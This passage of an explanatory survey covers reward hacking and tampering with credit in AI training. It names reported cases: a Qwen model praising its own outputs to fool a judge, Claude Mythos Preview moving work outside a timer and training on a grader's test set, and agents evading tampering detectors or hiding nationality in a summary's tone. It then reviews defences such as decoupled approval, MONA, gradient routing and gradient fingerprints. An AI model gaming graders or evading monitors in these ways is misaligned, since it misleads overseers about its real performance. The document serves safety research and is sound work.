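|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their tools, prompts and workflow | The model, tasks, scoring and choice of parents |
| The same, in the run on invented tool use | Also the markers that the scoring relied on | The hidden checking functions |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Their tools, prompts and control logic | The model, tasks, scoring and rating formula |
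| Hyperagents | Also the procedure for modifying agents | The model, tasks, scoring and choice of parents |
| Hyperagents, separate experiment | Also the choice of parents | The model, tasks and scoring |

None of these systems let agents edit the scoring code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept it fixed partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, but they note that agents may still exploit gaps in the evaluation. The tasks can also be a weakness. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Roesner and Kohno found that a corrupted benchmark can leave lasting flaws in such agents.

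### Self-praise in a large training run

Reports from large training runs describe similar exploits in less detail. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a paper about models that simulate computer environments. For example, such a model can take a command and predict what a real terminal would display. During reinforcement learning, a judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The score was the sum of the five ratings, with a maximum of 25.

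The model learned to include praise for itself in its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the simulation more accurate. This reward hacking exploited the judge's weaknesses and did not require access to the scoring code.

The Qwen team responded with three measures. They passed only the prediction to the judge, so praise in the model's reasoning could not affect the score. They had the judge check predictable content for an exact match, so praise could not raise the score there either. For some examples, a program checked the answer and gave either 0 or 25 points.

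The team combined the judge's and the program's scores in a ratio of 9 to 1. If these weights apply to each example, the program's check can't offset a large error by the judge. Suppose praise raises the judge's score for a wrong prediction from 15 to 20. The reward then rises by 4.5 points, while failing the program's check lowers it by only 2.5. The other two measures therefore matter, but the team gives no figures for how much each reduced the self-praise.

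The same training runs were also unstable. When the team took many examples from the same recorded session, the examples shared long opening passages and training soon collapsed. Using one example per session fixed this.

### Exploits in system cards

Developers also report exploits in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) compiles data on reward hacking from Anthropic's system cards, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of findings about Mythos Preview, describes two exploits first seen in that model, both in tests of its ability to do AI research.

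In one test, the model had to speed up code for training a language model. It found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation there, so the timed part only looked up the result. In the other, it found the grader's test set and trained its forecasting model on it.

Neither exploit changed the grader's code. The timer ran correctly but no longer measured the work, and the grader compared the forecasts with data the forecasting model had already seen. These are therefore weaker examples of tampering than node 114, which altered the signals its checker relied on. They also occurred in evaluations, so they don't show that training had rewarded those tricks. But if similar tasks in training had the same flaws, reinforcement learning would strengthen the behaviour.

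Anthropic seems to take this kind of risk seriously. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the training data.

### Models that help build their successors

An exploit in AI research can affect more than one test score. If a model writes the code, tasks or graders used to train the next model, its mistakes and habits can affect how that training assigns credit. The next model may then do even more of this work.

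Parts of this loop already exist. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes much of the code for its own later versions, which humans review. The Qwen team used an agent to draft the instructions for training their simulators. The agent revised each draft over ten rounds, using a separate model's comparison of the simulator's predictions with real results. Human reviewers approved every final version.

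Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude has also become better at choosing the next step in research. In an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, its score against human researchers rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

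These figures show that models have an opportunity to influence their successors' training, but they are not evidence of credit hijacking. The 26 percent covers research and development in general, much of which may have nothing to do with rewards or graders, and a model that does write a grader may write a good one.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports the company's warning about systems that fully improve themselves. Occasional misalignment in such systems could build on itself, becoming more common and harder to understand until humans can no longer control them. This is a concern, not a report of something Anthropic has observed.

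A trait could hijack credit in this way only if it influenced the model's work so that training strengthened the same trait in the next model. For instance, a model with a wordy style might write a grader that gives wordy answers higher scores, without any plan to preserve its style. To check for this, developers could collect answers from the model's successor and from unrelated models, then score them all with both the model's graders and independently written ones. If the model's graders consistently gave its successor higher scores, and human experts saw no difference in quality, that would be evidence of unearned credit.

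## Designs that separate a learner from its credit

Lenat's protected layer stopped Eurisko's rules from modifying some of the program's code, and the success-story algorithm rolled back changes that didn't raise the rate of reward. Both safeguards were part of particular programs, but other researchers have looked for designs that suit many kinds of learner. Several of these designs let the learner affect its credit but are meant to ensure that it gains nothing by doing so.

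### Planning with the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues study tampering in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. If the area contains *d* diamonds and *r* rocks, the agent's reward at each step is

$$R = \theta_d\,d + \theta_r\,r$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the right values are θ_d = 1 and θ_r = −1. But the program starts with both signs reversed. Two tiles on the grid let the agent flip these signs. A third tile represents the user, who sets both values correctly when the agent passes.

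An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up whatever rewards arrive, so it can gain by changing θ. The causal diagram shows this as a path from an action through θ to a later reward. Everitt and colleagues remove the path by having the agent judge every plan with its current reward function, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A plan that flips a sign in the reward function then scores no higher for doing so, because the agent still scores the results with the old sign.

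This agent has two versions. One predicts that a changed reward function would change its later behaviour, so it protects its current function, even if that function is wrong. The other plans as if its current function will control all its future actions, so it has no reason to protect or change it. The table assumes one diamond and two rocks, with room for all three in the goal area.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward it receives per step | Reward the designers intended |
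|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Makes both values positive and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, foresees changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores changes | Accepts the user's correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The third agent behaves best, but it has no reason to seek the correction either, so the user has to be able to reach it. The guarantee also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might change it to appear more cooperative.

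An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and the current reward function will count them. One remedy is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the grid instead of the camera image. An agent that knows about the pictures would not believe it had collected diamonds. But someone would have to write a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly, and Everitt and colleagues report no experiments with one.

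### Reward learning that an agent can rig

Sometimes the agent has to learn what to value while it acts. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two ways in which its actions can interfere. Let *h* be everything that happens in an episode, and let *e*(*h*) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable the learning process considers each one after *h*. The process is riggable if

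$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

depends on the policy π. In other words, the agent can shift what it expects to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are still open to influence.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows that parent's advice. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine.

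| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Independent answers, with either career equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not the average |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

In the third case, asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, although asking the father would have avoided this loss under both reward functions.

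An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so this isn't rigging. But the program will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

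Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the people would have written.

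One test of the remedy used a grid where the default policy was to ask the mother. When both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary learner avoided asking and went for the money. It expected a reward of 4.9 because, without an answer, it gave each career a probability of one half. Its true reward was −0.1. The agent with the remedy went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

The main objection is practical. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Many co-trained judges are probably riggable by this definition, since the policy's answers affect the standard the judge learns. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with the counterfactual remedy may ignore a real correction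 if the user would not have made it under the default policy. That could include a correction to a problem the agent caused.

### Approval for an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent can always tamper with its feedback. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks a supervisor about the other. The update uses the supervisor's approval to make the action it asked about more or less likely.

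Suppose the agent chooses between working, which deserves a score of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0. Tampering also adds 10 to whatever score arrives on that step. If the agent tampers half the time, the average scores are as follows:

| Action | Feedback on the action taken | Feedback on an independent action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Tampering scores higher with ordinary feedback, but decoupled feedback makes the bonus raise both averages equally, so work still averages 1 more than tampering. As in context swapping, the benefit no longer goes specifically to the behaviour that produced it.

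The proof for policy gradients is short. Let *k* be the action the agent asks about, δ(*k*) its deserved approval and *c* the corruption. Because *c* depends on the action taken, which is independent of *k*, the average update is

$$E[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = E[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + E[c]\,E[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The corruption, however large, therefore has no effect on the average update.

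This works only if the corruption is the same for every question. If tampering added 10 only to scores for tampering, the averages would be 1 for work and 5 for tampering, and the agent would learn to tamper. A manipulative assistant might cause this kind of corruption by persuading its user that manipulation is good.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

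| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
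| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single actions. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when they came across an opportunity but didn't seek one out. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and the best version earned about 7 percent less than the agent with secure rewards. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumes a supervisor who understands the task very well.

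The detector had worked almost perfectly on an agent that had not trained against it. But the penalized agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also train on single steps, but they keep feedback on the action taken. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer predicts how useful each action will be later, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval:

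$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,\bigl[r(s,a) + \text{approval}(s,a)\bigr]$$

The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. In the causal diagram, an action's objective depends on the current state, reward and approval, not on later rewards. The agent therefore gains nothing by arranging to deceive the overseer later, though it may still gain by deceiving the overseer now.

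In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, which made the program easy to write. Its reward rose while its performance on hidden tests stayed low. MONA used the same judge and differed only in that success with the program no longer reinforced the choice of tests. The model then earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, which makes the result less representative of normal training.

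In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide on the loan. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. It described one Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, then questioned the same finances when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality to English. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

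Farquhar and colleagues included a monitor to penalize mentions of nationality, but in one run they accidentally rewarded those mentions. The ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward from the second step can shape the first, but weak evidence that a monitor trains a model to hide things.

The overseer must judge a plan without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision and used that model's success as the approval for each summary, the agent again learned to signal nationality. This requirement greatly limits how developers can automate approval, because outcomes are often the easiest thing to measure.

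MONA also can't stop a hack that needs only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that returns the expected answer to each test. And MONA doesn't cover an outer loop, which can still favour long-term effects, as in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

MONA's drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

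### The result with and without a component

Counterfactual credit compares the result with what would have happened without a given component. If *G* is the evaluator's score, component *i* receives

$$c_i = G(\text{all components}) - G(\text{all components except } i)$$

In the earlier chess example, the program earns 9 points with or without the idle fourth rule, so that rule's credit is 9 − 9 = 0. A rule like H59 could add its name to every discovery without gaining any credit. A rule that takes part in every task but never changes the result also gets no credit.

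These credits need not add up to the total. If all three working rules were essential, removing any one would lower the total by 9 points, so each would receive 9. If two rules could each make a discovery alone, removing either would change nothing, and both would receive 0. Credit also depends on when the comparison removes a rule. Suppose rule A deletes rule B and then does B's job. If the comparison removes A after the deletion, nothing does the job and A looks indispensable. If it removes A before the deletion, B still does the job and A receives no credit.

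The comparison also takes a lot of computation. A program with 1,000 rules would need 1,000 extra runs to assign credit for one result, and more if the runs involve chance. If the evaluator is wrong, the method measures each component's effect on the error. For example, a persuasive sentence that raises a judge's score from 0.5 to 0.8 without improving the answer receives a credit of 0.3. Only an anchor, such as known answers, can show that the credit is unearned.

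*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Park, tests the method on a small scale. Park adapted COMA, a 2018 method that divides a reward among cooperating agents. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B discussed programming problems and wrote code together. A smaller frozen model scored the discussion and the code without seeing the tests. To calculate one agent's credit, Park replaced that agent's messages with newly sampled ones and had the frozen model give another score.

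| How each agent received credit | Judge's score | Programs that passed the tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Judge's direct grade for the agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

These are averages over five runs on 50 held-out problems. The small gap is surprising because the judge was easy to fool, giving one failing program a score of 0.9. One possible reason is that the replacement messages came from similar models. If all three agents routinely praised the team's work, the replacements would probably contain the same praise, so the scores would differ little.

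There is some doubt about what Park tested. According to the project's description, training multiplies an agent's credit by an advantage that is negative when the team scores below average. If the code does this, an agent that lowered the score in a below-average discussion would have its negative credit multiplied by a negative advantage, and the update would reinforce its behaviour. The result is interesting but needs a replication that rules out this problem.

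### Corrections that don't depend on one another

In the taqueria example, bad meat should change Remy's behaviour and leave Colette's and Alfredo's alone. Chang and colleagues turn this into a general requirement, which they call modularity. Given the record of a run *x* and the components *f*, the corrections δ should carry no information about one another:

$$I(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \mid x, f) = 0$$

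Information here means the length of the shortest program that could produce a correction, which is impossible to compute in general. The proposed test avoids that computation by having the designer draw the learning algorithm as a causal graph and check whether several corrections depend on a shared intermediate quantity.

Policy gradients fail this test. Suppose three actions each have a probability of 1/3, and the agent takes the first and receives a reward of 1. The corrections to the three preferences are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, because the probabilities must add up to 1. This weakens two actions the agent never tried. Simple Q-learning would update only the first action's estimate. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, since many corrections use the same total. Methods that look one step ahead pass if no two steps in the run lead to the same state. The components must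 also have separate weights, or changing one changes another.

Chang and colleagues' earlier auction with clones, a descendant of the Hayek machine and its property rights, is one algorithm that meets both conditions. They trained it on tasks with three decisions, then changed the task so that only the last decision had to be different. The auction adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a standard policy gradient method, although the two had learned the original task at similar speeds. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action also adapted more slowly than the auction. But this version did about as well as the auction in a test of returning to an old task, so separate weights may have been enough there.

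These experiments concern adaptation. Modularity is a weak defence against hijacking because it takes the record *x* as given, so it doesn't help if a component has falsified the record. In the earlier illustration of H59, each rule's rating changed independently of the others, and the idle rule still reached 999. Modularity can prevent Remy's mistake from weakening Colette, but if Colette signs Remy's best dishes, she will still get separate credit for them.

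Even without tampering, the guarantee covers only a single update. The components still influence one another over many updates, because each one's behaviour affects the data the others learn from.

### Putting suspected hacks where developers can delete them

Developers often have a monitor that catches some hacks and misses others. If they subtract reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to use the hacks the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor to decide which weights to update.

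1. They add two groups of neurons to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete later.
2. The model attempts tasks with both groups switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, the update changes only the group they will delete. Otherwise, it changes both groups.
4. They also train the model with only the group they will keep, usually on separate tasks that it can't hack.
5. After training, they delete the other group.

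In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both a solution and the code for testing it, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor recognized tests that always passed, but not two other kinds of cheating.

| Training | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty when the monitor raised an alarm | about 26% |
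| Two groups of neurons, but no routing | about 22% |
| Gradient routing | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model never used the detectable hack, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. With routing, it used the detectable hack on up to 38 percent of attempts until the researchers deleted the second group. The final model solved 79 percent of the puzzles in a version where it could not cheat, up from 60 percent before training.

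One likely reason is that a detected hack still earned full reward, so the model had little to gain by searching for another hack. Ward and colleagues suggest that the neurons they later deleted may also have absorbed some of what the model learned from undetected hacks, but they found only weak evidence for this.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained hacks. Only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the resulting model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30 percent for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without such a prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and routing had no clear advantage. They ran each method only once.

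The method can fail if the model always cheats, because it then never produces an honest solution to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the neurons that the developers delete. A hack that escapes the monitor earns no extra reward, but it updates the neurons that the developers keep, so it can still survive. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which a penalty was known to fail. Their reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors with fixed blind spots, so it is unclear how well routing would work with the language-model judges that developers are more likely to use.

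### Detecting hacks from the updates they would cause

A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning may miss a hack that looks like honest work. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, published in April, examine how the model's weights would change if it trained on that reasoning. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, they compute

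$$F(x,y) = \mathrm{normalize}\bigl(M\,\nabla_\phi L(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here *L* is low when the model assigns the response a high probability, φ is a small set of weights added to five layers, and *M* is a fixed random matrix that compresses the gradient into a shorter list of numbers, called the response's fingerprint.

Standard clustering then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer (in the experiments, a strong language model) reads the 16 responses nearest each group's centre and decides which group contains the hacks. The method scores each remaining response by its distance from the two centres.

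Wang and colleagues tested this on mathematics and programming problems with hints that gave away the answer, and on multiple-choice logic questions where the model could guess. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of hacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On logic and programming, fingerprints scored about 80 percent. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the answer, scored about 60 percent. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40 percent on logic and 10 percent on programming. The comparison slightly favoured fingerprints, because the other two methods used no labelled examples.

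They also used fingerprints to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, collected correct answers from the model, filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives true accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Problems without the hints | 48.4 | 36.5 |
| Problems with the hints, no intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 |
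| Stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Stopped early, then random correct answers | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Stopped early, then answers filtered by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 |
| Stopped early, then answers filtered by fingerprint | 37.1 | 23.3 |

Stopping early accounted for most of the difference between 5.7 and 37.1 percent accuracy in mathematics. Fingerprints added another 6.6 points, but accuracy remained well below that of a model trained without the hints. In programming, fingerprints were the only filter that improved on stopping early.

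Detection worsened once more than 90 percent of the responses were hacks, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. Developers would therefore need to use the method before hacks dominate, when they may not yet suspect a problem.

Fingerprints might also become less reliable if developers used them throughout training. The filter determines which responses the model learns from, so hacks with ordinary-looking fingerprints would be reinforced more than those that stand out. Wang and colleagues filtered the data only once, so the model had little opportunity to learn to evade the filter the way Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to evade its detector.
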